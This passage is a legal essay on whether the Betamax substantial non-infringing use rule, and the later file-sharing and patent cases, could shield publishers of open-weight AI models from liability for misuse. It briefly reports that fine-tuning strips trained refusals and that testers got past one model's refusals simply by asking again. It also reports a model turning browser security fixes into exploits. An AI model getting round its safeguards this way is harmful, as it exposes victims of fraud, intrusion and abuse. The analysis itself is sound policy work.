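# Applying the Substantial Non-Infringing Use Test to Open-Weight AI Models

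## What the test asks, and why released weights are a hard case

Under the substantial non-infringing use test in US copyright law, selling a product that customers can use to infringe is not by itself contributory infringement if the product is capable of substantial lawful use. The rule does not protect a seller who also encourages customers to infringe.

The Supreme Court adopted the substantial non-infringing use test in *Sony v. Universal* (1984), after film studios sued the maker of the Betamax home video recorder. AI developers now publish models that anyone can download and use for almost any purpose, including fraud and computer intrusion, and courts and legislators have to decide when, if ever, the publisher should be held responsible for what others do with them. Lawyers have already begun to draw on copyright law. In *Cox v. Sony Music* (2026), the Supreme Court held that knowing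 about customers' infringement does not make a company liable for it. The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) that the decision could have significant implications for AI developers whose users generate infringing output. The comparison with copyright is easiest for infringing output, but much of the worry about published models concerns harms unrelated to copyright.

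### Answering for someone else's act

Suppose a company sells key-cutting machines, and a buyer uses one to copy a neighbour's key and burgle the house. The burglar bears direct liability, which is responsibility for one's own unlawful act. If the law also holds the company liable, that is secondary liability, which is responsibility for someone else's unlawful act. Victims may want to sue the company because the burglar may be penniless or impossible to find. But almost every tool eventually contributes to some wrong, so the law needs a reason beyond the sale itself to hold the seller liable, such as the machine having no lawful use or the company having advertised it to burglars.

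Congress wrote direct liability into the US Copyright Act, while judges developed contributory liability from the common law, as the think tank AEI noted in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*. The 1984 rule is therefore a limit that judges placed on a doctrine they had developed themselves, and it does not automatically apply to burglary, fraud, or anything else outside copyright.

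### Publishing a model and hosting one

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that a training program adjusts until the model performs well on its training data. They are stored as a large file. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a study of copyright at each stage from training data to finished output, calls a model by itself "an inert artifact" because someone with technical skill and enough computing power has to run it before it produces anything.

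The provider of a hosted model runs it on its own servers, so it can log and filter users' requests and close their accounts. The developer of an open-weight model posts the model file, usually on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines without contacting the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, but fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that a developer trained in.

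"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to misuse a model.

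A developer that hosts a model can still withdraw it after launch. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. No developer could do that with weights it had already published. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a developer gives up at release: monitoring use, banning users, improving safeguards as weaknesses appear, and withdrawing the model. The developer cannot get these options back. The *Frontier Open-Weight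 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds labelling to the list, because users can remove any mark meant to show that a text or image came from an AI.

The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights, and these are often weak. When AISI tested the hacking skills of recent open-weight models, safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

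A developer can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Standard open-source licences do not allow such terms, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), so some developers write their own. The legal basis for these licences is uncertain, because copyright requires a human author and no settled precedent establishes that anyone owns a copyright in model weights. A licence also does little to deter a person who already intends to commit a crime.

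Published weights are therefore rather like the Betamax, which Sony sold with no continuing relationship to the buyer. But a downloader can retrain a model into something its developer would never have released, whereas a Betamax stayed the machine Sony had built. A developer also cannot end the supply by taking down the file, as Sony could have by closing its factory, because anyone with a copy can make more.

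The loss of control therefore supports two opposed arguments. Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that legal duties should follow what an actor knows and controls, so developers would not have to police uses they cannot observe. The opposing argument is that the developer chose to give up control, knowing that the choice was permanent. Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different times. If a developer published the weights in January, it makes little sense to fault it for failing to stop a user in March, but it is fair to ask whether it took enough care in January. Any workable rule for open-weight models has to concentrate on the care taken at release.

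### Open-weight models in late 2026

The question matters more because open-weight models are only months behind hosted ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score on a general index of ability and the public release of the weights of a model with the same score. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 4 November 2026, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. Companies may have had equally strong models in private earlier.

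The gap is somewhat wider in hacking skill. AISI put it at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October, using different tests. The gap is wider still in scientific work. On one benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, according to Hugging Face figures reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

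Hugging Face now hosts more than three million public models, 凤凰网 reported, and developers have built over 170,000 of them on Alibaba's Qwen family. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models, some were about 400 times the size of others. The largest require expertise and expensive hardware to run, so for now mainly well-funded groups can misuse them in the most serious ways.

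The United States does little to regulate the release of open-weight models, so more depends on who is liable afterwards. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open source. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models reportedly did not yet cover open ones in August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

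### Four tests, two of them about design

The rule closest to the 1984 decision is the *capability test*, under which the maker is liable only if the thing, as built, has no substantial lawful use. The key-cutting machine passes because homeowners need spare keys. Practically every general-purpose AI model also passes, because it has substantial lawful uses.

Under the much stricter *safer-design test*, the maker is liable if it left out a reasonable precaution that would have reduced the harm. American courts ask a similar question in product liability cases, such as when an injured worker argues that a saw's manufacturer could have fitted a guard at modest cost. If a cheap sensor would have stopped the key-cutting machine from copying keys stamped "do not duplicate", the company would likely be liable, however many keys its customers have cut lawfully.

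People who say that liability should depend on a model's design may mean either the capability test or the safer-design test, which can give opposite results. Suppose an open-weight model writes both good software and good malware, and its developer skipped an affordable step that would have made the malware worse. Under the capability test, the developer wins because the model can write good software, so the developer had no legal reason to take the step. Under the safer-design test, the developer probably loses, because the good software counts in its favour only to the extent that the step would have made that software worse.

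The safer-design test is difficult to apply to open-weight models because a precaution has to keep working when someone tries to remove it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes research on safety tools for such models as limited and sets out 16 unsolved technical problems. A court cannot easily blame a developer for omitting a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. It could still ask whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities, or should have kept the model on its own servers. Treating hosting as a reasonable precaution would bring the test close to a ban on releasing some models, but without it there may be few effective precautions that a court could fault a developer for omitting.

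Under the *usage-mix test*, liability depends on what share of customers' actual use is unlawful or harmful, so the key-cutting company would lose if most of its machines ended up with burglars. The provider of a hosted model could at least sample its logs to estimate that share, but nobody has the figures for an open-weight model. Hugging Face can count downloads, but a download may lead to no use or to millions of uses. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, publishes traffic rankings, and Mozilla found that open-weight models took eight of the top ten places by volume in August 2026. Those rankings leave out everyone who runs a model privately, and that group probably includes the users with the most to hide.

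Under the *inducement test*, liability depends on whether the maker's words or acts encouraged the unlawful use. An advertisement promising entry to any house on the street would make the key-cutting company liable. Evidence is often easy to find because developers describe and promote their models in public. The test's weakness is that a careless developer who says nothing incriminating is not liable under it.

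Courts mix these ideas in practice. The 1984 rule combines a capability test with an exception for encouragement. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled against a file-sharing company. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, lists the company's failure to build filtering tools among the signs of intent in that case, so a gap in a product's design can be evidence of its maker's purpose.

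### What "non-infringing" means outside copyright

Under copyright law, a use infringes if it copies or otherwise exploits a protected work without permission and no exception applies. People mostly fear other misuses of open-weight models, including fraud, hacking, fake sexual images of real people, and help with biological or other weapons. Applying the test to these misuses requires replacing "non-infringing" with another word, and the two obvious candidates give different results.

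A test based on "lawful" uses relies on rules that legislatures have already written, but those rules vary from place to place. A faked video of a politician may be legal in one state and a crime in the next. A test based on "harmless" uses would count the fake as harmful even where it is legal, but a judge would have to decide without a statute which uses are bad enough to count.

With either word, the same output can fall on both sides of the line. Open-source maintainers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and in the meantime an attacker can study the fix to learn what was broken. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. A security team might pay for the same work to test its own defences.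 The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier version, to help defend itself during a breach. An attack differs from a defensive test in whether the system's owner has permitted it, and the weights contain no record of that permission.

The word "substantial" travels even less well. An infringing copy usually costs the copyright owner no more than a lost sale, so in copyright the number of bad uses is a rough guide to the damage. Attacks with AI can be rare and ruinous. Imagine a model that people use a million times. Each lawful use is worth one dollar, and one use in 100,000 is an attack that costs its victims a million dollars. Lawful uses make up 99.999 per cent of the total and yield just under $1 million in benefit, while the ten attacks cost $10 million. More generally, the harm exceeds the benefit when

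*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*,

where *p* is the harmful share of uses, *h* the average harm from each of them, and *b* the average benefit of each lawful use. A usage-mix test measures only *p*. A capability test stops once it is clear that the lawful uses are substantial, which in this example they plainly are.

Defenders of a lenient rule can answer that the same arithmetic applies to cars and fertiliser, and that the law deals with those by punishing offenders and regulating the worst dangers directly. That is a good answer where the police can find the offender and money can repair the damage, but a poor one for a biological weapon. Nobody knows how often such cases will arise. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models and warns against taking this as evidence of safety. The warning goes a little too far, since the absence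 of such misuse is some evidence about the safety of the models available so far, though much weaker evidence about the more capable models that follow.

### Who stands between release and harm

Several people may act after a developer publishes weights and before someone gets hurt. Suppose a company releases a general image model. A hobbyist fine-tunes it to produce nudes and uploads the variant to a model-sharing site. A small business downloads the variant and hosts it behind a phone app, and a user of the app makes a fake nude of a colleague.

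The user is directly liable where the law forbids such images. The app's operator can see the requests and block them. The sharing site can remove the variant, but not the copies people have already downloaded. The hobbyist made the change that turned a general tool into a specialised one. The original developer, who may have more money than the others combined, can no longer intervene. The developer could also be directly liable if a court found that the weights themselves contained copies of protected pictures, since distributing them could then infringe regardless of what users did.

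Rules written for a single manufacturer fit this chain badly. European product liability law partly distinguishes between the parties in it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the law treats a business as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product or sells it under its own name, and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. California had a similar problem with a 2025 law requiring operating system providers to collect users' ages. Slater describes how legislators revised it after volunteer projects without user accounts objected that they could not comply.

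Duties on the app's operator or the sharing site work only when the harm happens through their services. A user with the right hardware and some skill can download the original weights, fine-tune them and run the result at home. The only parties involved are then the user and the original developer.

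## The Betamax case: a product capable of lawful use (1984)

Sony's Betamax recorded television broadcasts onto reusable tape. A built-in tuner let owners record one channel while watching another, and a timer let them record while they were out. In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony in a federal court in California. They argued that Betamax owners infringed copyright by taping the studios' films and programmes, and that Sony was responsible because it had sold them the machines. The studios sought damages, Sony's profits and an injunction against further sales, but sought nothing from the owners.

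Sony won the trial and lost the first appeal, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for it by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, recounts that the justices first voted five to four against Sony. Justice O'Connor then found that she could not agree with the draft opinion, the Court heard the case again, and she changed sides. Americans owned about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial, and manufacturers had sold about 10 million by the time the case reached the Supreme Court.

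### What people recorded

Both sides surveyed several hundred Betamax owners in 1978 and found that most mainly used the machine for "time-shifting", which meant recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. In the studios' own survey, 75.4 per cent of owners time-shifted at least half the time. Many owners also kept tapes, and the average owner had between 25 and 32.

Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, found that time-shifting was lawful in two situations. The first was when the copyright owner did not object. Officials from the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they did not mind home recording, and so did Fred Rogers, who produced a popular children's programme. An educational station in Los Angeles published a guide telling viewers which programmes they could tape. Of the 107 programmes in one edition, viewers had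 permission for some home taping of 58 per cent and unrestricted taping of almost 20 per cent. The two studios together accounted for well under 10 per cent of television programming, so the majority worried that a ruling for them would stop recording that other owners welcomed.

Nobody established how much of the recording was authorised, and the trial judge declined to estimate the lawful share. In Sony's survey, sports of all kinds made up only 7.3 per cent of Betamax use, while entertainment shows made up more than 80 per cent of the programmes people recorded. Justice Blackmun added in his dissent that the leagues might not own the copyright in the broadcasts. The station's guide showed which programmes viewers were free to tape, but not which ones they taped.

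The majority also held that time-shifting was lawful even when the copyright owner objected, because it was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The copying was private and noncommercial, and the studios had already invited viewers to watch the programmes free of charge. The studios admitted that they had suffered no harm so far and failed to prove that future harm was likely.

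The reach of the case depends heavily on the fair use ruling. Blackmun conceded that if time-shifting was fair use, Sony would win under almost any definition of contributory infringement, because most people used the machine for time-shifting. The Betamax would therefore have passed a test based on its actual uses as well as one based on its capabilities. The majority did treat authorised recording as sufficient by itself, and that holding depends on a lenient rule. But the Court never had to decide how to treat a product that customers mostly use unlawfully.

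Blackmun would have adopted a form of the usage-mix test in which a maker escapes liability if a significant portion of the product's use is lawful, but may be liable if virtually all of it infringes. He wanted to send the case back so that the trial court could measure the proportions.

The justices also disagreed about whether Sony had encouraged infringement. Its advertisements had suggested that owners record "favorite shows" or "build a library", and the only copyright warning was in the instruction booklet. The majority relied on the trial judge's finding that the advertisements had not influenced any of the copying in evidence. Blackmun thought Sony had induced infringement. In *Grokster*, the Court later reinterpreted *Sony* as a rule about when judges may infer a bad purpose from the product alone.

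### Three wordings of one test

The majority stated its test in three ways within a few lines. It first said that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if customers widely use the product "for legitimate, unobjectionable purposes". It then said that the product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Finally, it asked whether the Betamax was capable of "commercially significant" noninfringing uses. Ochoa notes that none of the three matches the wording of the patent statute from which the Court borrowed the rule.

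Wide lawful use depends on what customers do, so a maker can prove it only after the product has been on sale for a while, whereas it can assess the product's capability beforehand. Only the capability wording therefore gives the developer of an open-weight model an answer before it publishes the weights. The word "merely" also suggests that wide lawful use is enough to protect a maker but is not necessary.

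The majority declined to say how much use would be "commercially significant." The phrase probably means that enough people want the product for lawful purposes to support a market. It cannot require users to make money, because home time-shifting was noncommercial and still qualified. For example, a dozen vaccine laboratories might have excellent reasons to run a model that predicts which mutations would help a virus spread, so the model is capable of substantial lawful use. But so few laboratories downloading a free file may not amount to a commercially significant market.

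Courts have not settled on whether a product's non-infringing uses must be "substantial" or "commercially significant". According to *Nice Questions Unanswered*, an article in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, the appeals court in *Grokster* used the "commercially significant" wording when it ruled for the distributors of file-sharing software. Both terms still appear in *Cox v. Sony Music*. The choice of wording could decide a case about a specialised model, though it hardly matters for a general-purpose one.

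Blackmun's main objection was to the word "capable". He thought that only "the most unimaginative manufacturer" would fail to find a lawful use for a copying machine, so almost everyone would pass the test. His objection is stronger for AI. Even a model fine-tuned to write fraudulent emails could help a company train its staff to recognise them. For the test to exclude anything, courts have to consider whether a lawful use is realistic, and patent cases offer some guidance on this.

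### Why the Court turned to patent law

Because contributory liability in copyright is judge-made, the studios had to rely on earlier cases. Their main one was *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), in which the Supreme Court held a film company liable for selling an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben Hur* to distributors, who arranged for cinemas to show it. The majority in *Sony* distinguished that case because Kalem had supplied the work itself, whereas Sony supplied only a machine and the studios broadcast the works. An AI model that can reproduce pictures or text from its training data may be closer to Kalem's film than to Sony's machine.

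*Sony* was the first case in which anyone asked a court to hold a manufacturer liable under copyright law for how people used its machine, according to Marquette Law School. Earlier copyright cases concerned people who dealt directly with the infringer, such as a dance hall owner who hired a band. Patent law had addressed manufacturers' liability for much longer.

Under section 271(c) of the US Patent Act, a seller is liable for contributory infringement if it sells a component of a patented machine, or a material or apparatus for use in a patented process, and three things are true:

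- The item is a material part of the invention.
- The seller knows that it is especially made or adapted for use in infringing the patent.
- The item is not a "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use".

A staple article is an ordinary good with other uses. Blackmun gave the example of paper and ink for a patented printing machine. A company that invents the machine deserves control over it, but if the company could also sue everyone who sold ink to the machine's owners, it would in effect control the sale of ink, which it did not invent.

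The majority saw the same danger in the studios' claim, which would let two companies with a small share of television block the sale of video recorders or charge Sony for permission to sell them. Blackmun answered that the majority had confused liability with the remedy. A court could hold Sony liable without banning the Betamax, for example by ordering it to pay a continuing royalty. Sony might also be able to build a recorder that let broadcasters jam the recording of particular programmes. The majority thought a royalty would only mean that the studios were willing to license a monopoly they had no right to.

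The monopoly argument applies well to copyright claims against AI developers, because a film studio that could stop the release of an image model would control a tool that people mostly use for pictures the studio does not own. The argument applies poorly to other harms. For example, a fraud victim who wins damages from a developer does not gain a monopoly.

Outside copyright, a simpler worry remains, which Blackmun shared, that trade would suffer badly if sellers were liable for every misuse of ordinary goods. That is a good reason to limit developers' liability, but it does not require a rule as lenient as the capability test. A legislature could instead cap damages or require only reasonable precautions.

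### What counts as a substantial use

*Sony* did not define "substantial". According to Klarquist's *Patent Defenses*, a law firm's digest of cases, the term's meaning in patent law remains unsettled, but any reasonable use counts, even one that is not commercially viable. The virus model would be more likely to pass the test under that reading than under "commercially significant".

The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, gave a fuller definition in *Vita-Mix v. Basic Holding* (2009), which Open Casebook's *Secondary Liability* reprints. Lawful uses are substantial when they are "not unusual, farfetched, illusory, impractical, occasional, aberrant, or experimental". Vita-Mix had patented a way to prevent air pockets from forming around a blender's blades by positioning a plunger above them. Basic Holding sold blenders with a "stir stick" that could do the same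 if left still. Stirring with it to break up air pockets did not infringe.

Vita-Mix offered a survey in which some people inserted the stick and did not stir. The majority held that how often people infringed did not show whether stirring was a substantial use, and ruled that Basic was not a contributory infringer. Judge Bryson disagreed. On Vita-Mix's evidence, nearly everyone would infringe as soon as they switched the blender on, and people could avoid infringing altogether only by stirring constantly. Bryson thought a lawful use might not be substantial if people can achieve it only with exceptional care.

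A general-purpose model passes the test on either view, because translation and programming are realistic, lawful uses. Under the majority's approach, it would pass even if a large minority of its users were fraudsters. Bryson's approach would be stricter than the majority's for a specialised model that has lawful uses in theory but is seldom used for them.

### Whether a dangerous capability is a component

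A maker might try to pass the test by attaching something useful to a product that otherwise has only unlawful uses. The Federal Circuit addressed this in *Ricoh Co. v. Quanta Computer, Inc.* (2008). Ricoh held patents on methods of writing data to optical discs, and Quanta sold drives that could read and write discs. The trial judge ruled for Quanta because reading discs was a substantial lawful use.

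The appeals court disagreed. At that stage of the case, it had to accept Ricoh's evidence that the drives contained separate parts whose only use was to carry out the patented methods. Quanta would have been liable for selling such a part alone, the court reasoned, so it should not escape liability by putting the part inside a larger product. The dissent in *Ricoh Co. v. Quanta Computer, Inc.* objected that Quanta had sold only whole drives.

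The court applied the same reasoning to the blenders in *Vita-Mix*. Basic also supplied a flat cap, which let customers use the blender without the stick, but the judges ignored it because it was a separable extra. They counted stirring because the stick's joint, its rubber ring and the ribbing on the jug were there to make stirring work.

Blackmun had made a similar argument in *Sony*. People could also use a Betamax to play prerecorded tapes or make home movies, but neither use needed the tuner, and the studios did not object to recorders without one. He would therefore have ignored those uses when deciding whether the Betamax had enough lawful ones.

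The first argument for treating a model's dangerous capability as a separate component is that developers could otherwise evade liability by bundling it with lawful ones. Suppose a developer trains a model solely to make fake nudes of real people, then combines it with an ordinary chatbot. If a court looks only at the whole product, the chatbot's lawful uses will shield the developer from liability for the nudes. Some models have separable parts, such as adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change how a model behaves when a user loads the two together. An adapter that only makes fake nudes closely resembles the disc-writing parts in *Ricoh*. A plaintiff could go further and argue that any ability the developer added in a distinct round of training is also a component. Ricoh argued that Quanta could have sold drives that only read discs, and a developer could likewise have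 skipped that round.

Most abilities of a general-purpose model, however, have no clear boundary. A model that can find a flaw in a program in order to repair it can often exploit the flaw too, and it draws on much of the same training to do both. A court would need evidence about the particular model to determine how cleanly a developer can remove one ability and keep the rest. Under *Ricoh*, liability also requires that the separable part have no substantial lawful use. Hacking ability would probably have such a use even as a separate file, since security teams use it to test their own systems.

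The result also depends on who describes the component, because a plaintiff can describe an ability of any product so narrowly that it has no lawful use. The Betamax could copy Universal's films for illegal sale, and Sony would have lost if that ability had counted as a component. The court in *Ricoh* avoided this problem by identifying a technical part first and then considering what people could do with it. If a court instead started with the harm and defined a "capability" to match, the 1984 rule would protect no product.

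The component argument is therefore strong against adapters and other add-ons with no realistic lawful use, but weak against abilities spread throughout a general-purpose model, which may be more dangerous.

### A product that buyers can rebuild

The majority contrasted Sony, which had no contact with Betamax owners after the sale, with defendants in earlier cases who could control what the infringer did. In this respect, the developer of an open-weight model is more like Sony than the provider of a hosted model is. But the justices had no reason to consider a product that its buyers could rebuild.

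For an open-weight model, "capable" could refer to what the model does as published or to what it could do after inexpensive fine-tuning. Under the 1984 rule, the broader reading can only help the developer, because new lawful uses count in its favour and new unlawful uses are disregarded. A developer that makes its model very easy to adapt for crime is therefore no worse off under the rule than one that makes this difficult.

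Bryson's opinion in *Vita-Mix* gives an example closer to the problem. Suppose a device infringes a patent only if the buyer removes some screws. Bryson would not ordinarily hold the manufacturer liable unless it encouraged buyers to remove them. If the manufacturer ships the device without the screws in place, so that ordinary use infringes, it could be liable even if it supplies the screws and explains how to insert them.

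The refusals that a developer trains into a model resemble the screws. By this reasoning, a developer that releases a model with refusals has a better defence than one that leaves them out, at least if the model's ordinary use without them would be unlawful. But Bryson did not discuss how tightly the manufacturer has to fasten the screws, and a large part of the complaint about open-weight models is that their refusals are easy to remove. Each buyer of Bryson's device also has to remove the screws separately, whereas one person can strip the refusals from a model and upload the result for everyone.

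The person who uploads a fine-tuned variant has also made a product, and a court can apply the test to that product separately. A variant whose only realistic use is making fake nudes could fail, while the original model would still pass because it has thousands of lawful uses.

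## The file-sharing cases: counting uses and proving encouragement (2001 to 2005)

Once people began swapping music over the internet, courts had to decide how to treat products that customers mostly used unlawfully, a question the Betamax case had left open. Record companies and film studios could not realistically sue millions of teenagers, so they sued the companies that supplied the software. In three cases between 2001 and 2005, judges considered what the company knew about particular files, what it would have cost to reduce the infringement, and whether it had encouraged the infringement.

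### Napster: knowledge of particular files

Napster's free program let people copy music files from one another. The songs stayed on users' computers, while Napster's servers kept a central index of file names. When a user searched for a song and picked a copy, the servers helped the user's computer connect to the one holding that copy. Record companies won a preliminary injunction, which is a court order made before a full trial, and Napster appealed.

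In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit accepted that up to 87 per cent of the files on offer might be copyrighted, but thought the trial judge had focused too much on how people were using Napster and too little on how they might use it later. It ruled against Napster mainly because the company knew about specific infringing files and had not removed them. The recording industry's trade association had told Napster about more than 12,000 such files. Napster said it had cut off the users who offered them, but the songs were still available. Sean Parker, a co-founder, had also written that the company needed to remain ignorant of users' real names "since they are exchanging pirated music".

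Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, an operator that learns of specific infringing material on its system and fails to remove it contributes to the infringement. Without such information, an operator is not liable merely because its system makes infringement possible. The court also found that Napster was probably liable under a separate theory, vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise it. The judges held that the 1984 rule is no defence to that claim. Ochoa writes that Napster could not comply with the revised injunction and had to shut down.

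The provider of a hosted model has control over its users, as Napster did. So does a model-sharing site, which also stores the models themselves, whereas Napster never stored the songs. But if an illustrator complains that someone is using downloaded weights to copy her drawings, the developer of those weights has no index like Napster's from which to remove infringing material.

A rule that bases liability on knowledge and control can therefore reward developers for giving up both. Anderson argues in a student note on AI and secondary liability that current copyright doctrine may discourage responsible oversight for this reason. File-sharing companies had already responded to such a rule by building networks without a central index.

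### Aimster: the cost of prevention

Aimster, another music-swapping service, worked through instant-messaging programs such as AOL's. It encrypted everything users sent one another, and its owner argued that he could not know which songs they were copying. Judge Posner rejected this defence in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003) because deliberately avoiding knowledge counts as having it. He compared the owner to a drug dealer who pretended to fiddle under the hood of his car during a sale. Posner accepted that encryption is a legitimate way to protect privacy, but he would not let a company use it to escape liability.

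Posner also thought both sides had misread the Betamax case. The record companies argued, in effect, that one known infringing use was enough to make a company liable, while Aimster argued that one possible lawful use was enough to protect it. Posner answered with two examples from criminal law. A shopkeeper who sells slinky dresses is not an accomplice to prostitution just because some customers are prostitutes, but the owner of a massage parlour is an accomplice if the staff only ever sell sex, even though they could give massages.

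Aimster looked more like the massage parlour. Posner himself suggested five lawful uses for it, such as sharing songs by new bands that wanted an audience, but the company had no evidence that anyone had ever used it for anything except infringement. He held that a lawful use must be reasonably probable, not just physically possible. This requirement partly addresses Justice Blackmun's complaint that almost any product is "capable" of some lawful use.

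Posner then added that if a service has lawful uses but its infringing uses are also substantial, the provider must show that eliminating or at least substantially reducing the infringing uses would have been disproportionately costly. This is a form of the safer-design test that puts the burden of proof on the provider. Aimster could have left out the encryption and monitored its users, and it did not show that encryption added important value or saved much money. In *Aimster and Optimal Targeting*, Levinson (2007) reads the decision as an application of the economics of gatekeeper liability, which means holding responsible someone well placed to stop other people's wrongdoing.

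The rule is hard to reconcile with the Betamax case. Posner noted that Sony could have reduced infringement by leaving out the fast-forward button, which owners used to skip advertisements, and that the majority in 1984 had not discussed such changes. He also did not need the rule to decide the Aimster case, because Aimster had already failed to show any lawful use.

For open-weight models, the result would depend on which precautions a court considered. A developer of an image model might be able to remove pornography from the training data without much reducing the model's other abilities. Keeping the model on the developer's own servers would prevent more misuse, but users could then no longer run it privately, study its weights or adapt it freely. Aimster pointed to no comparable benefits of its encryption.

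Posner's rule requires the developer to prove how burdensome it would be to prevent infringement, so the shortage of research on safeguards for open-weight models counts against the developer. Anderson favours a related approach, in which a court would ask whether a feasible alternative existed at the time of release and whether it would have prevented enough infringement to justify the loss in usefulness. He would also have courts consider the developer's conduct, including whether it tested the model by trying to make it produce unwanted output.

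### Grokster: software its makers could not control

Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing programs that did not need a central index. Grokster's program sent searches to users' computers that were temporarily indexing files. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, mostly passed a search from one user's computer to the next. Neither company could see which files people were copying. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software.

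The trial court and the Ninth Circuit ruled for the companies. The appeals judges reasoned that the software had lawful uses and that the companies never knew about a specific infringement when they could have done something about it. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the first music-piracy case in which a court protected the makers of file-sharing software. The Supreme Court unanimously set the decision aside in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005).

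*Grokster* is the closest copyright parallel to a release of model weights. As Ochoa points out, no court order could stop the programs from working once they were on users' computers. The parallel is imperfect, though, because both companies kept sending advertisements to users' screens, and Grokster emailed warnings to some users whom copyright owners had complained about. A developer that only posts weights has less contact with users than either company had.

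### Whether ten per cent is enough

The studios hired a statistician to search the network that Grokster's users shared. He found that nearly 90 per cent of the files on offer were copyrighted, according to the opinions in the case, which the World Intellectual Property Organization reproduces in full. The studios and record companies owned or controlled 75 per cent of the files, and another 15 per cent were probably copyrighted. The statistician lacked the information to classify the remaining 10 per cent.

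The companies disputed the figure and pointed out that some musicians allowed people to share their work. The study counted files on offer, which is weak evidence of how often people downloaded each one. But the companies conceded that most downloads infringed.

The studios asked the Court to hold that the 1984 rule does not protect a product used "principally" for infringement. The main opinion left that question undecided. Two groups of three justices addressed it in separate opinions and reached opposite conclusions.

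Justice Breyer thought 10 per cent lawful use was enough. Justice Stevens, who had written the 1984 Betamax decision, and Justice O'Connor, whose change of mind had decided that case, joined his opinion. Breyer calculated that only about 9 per cent of Betamax recordings had been of sports, religious and educational programmes whose owners did not object. He conceded that 10 per cent might be too little if it could never grow, but he expected people to share more and more lawful material, such as historical recordings and free software. In his view, the Betamax rule protects a product unless customers will use it almost exclusively to infringe.

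Justice Ginsburg, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Kennedy, found no such rule in the Betamax decision. She thought the evidence of lawful use was mostly anecdotal. For example, the owner of a film archive had declared that he welcomed people sharing his films through Grokster. When lawyers questioned him, he said he had "no understanding of Grokster" and did not know whether any user had shared one of his films. She added that even a large number of lawful copies might be insignificant compared with billions of infringing ones.

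Ginsburg's argument about the numbers was stronger. Breyer's 9 per cent was a share of recordings that people had made, while the 10 per cent was a share of files that people might not have downloaded, and nobody had shown that those files were lawful. The 9 per cent also left out time-shifting that was lawful as fair use, although Breyer could reply that the 1984 decision did not depend on fair use.

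He argued more persuasively that inventors who must produce business plans and market forecasts to earn protection cannot know before launch whether a court will find the evidence good enough. A wrong guess could be ruinous, because the law allowed damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work even without proof of loss. For 10,000 songs, that comes to $7.5 million to $300 million.

Anderson applies Breyer's figure to AI and thinks it very likely that at least 10 per cent of the uses of generative models are lawful. That seems right for a general-purpose model, so the dispute between the justices would hardly matter.

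Ginsburg criticised the lower courts for failing to distinguish clearly between uses of Grokster's own software and uses of file-sharing in general. That distinction could decide a case about a specialised variant of an open-weight model. By the same reasoning, the developer of a face-swapping model could not rely on the fact that film studios use face-swapping. It would need evidence that studios use, or are likely to use, that particular model.

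Such evidence is harder to find for open-weight models than it was for Grokster. Anyone could join the file-sharing network and search it, but nobody can search the output of models running on private computers. An investigator could search a model-sharing site and count the variants built to make fake nudes. That count would have the same weakness as the statistician's study, because a list of what is available does not show what people use.

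### Encouragement as a separate ground for liability

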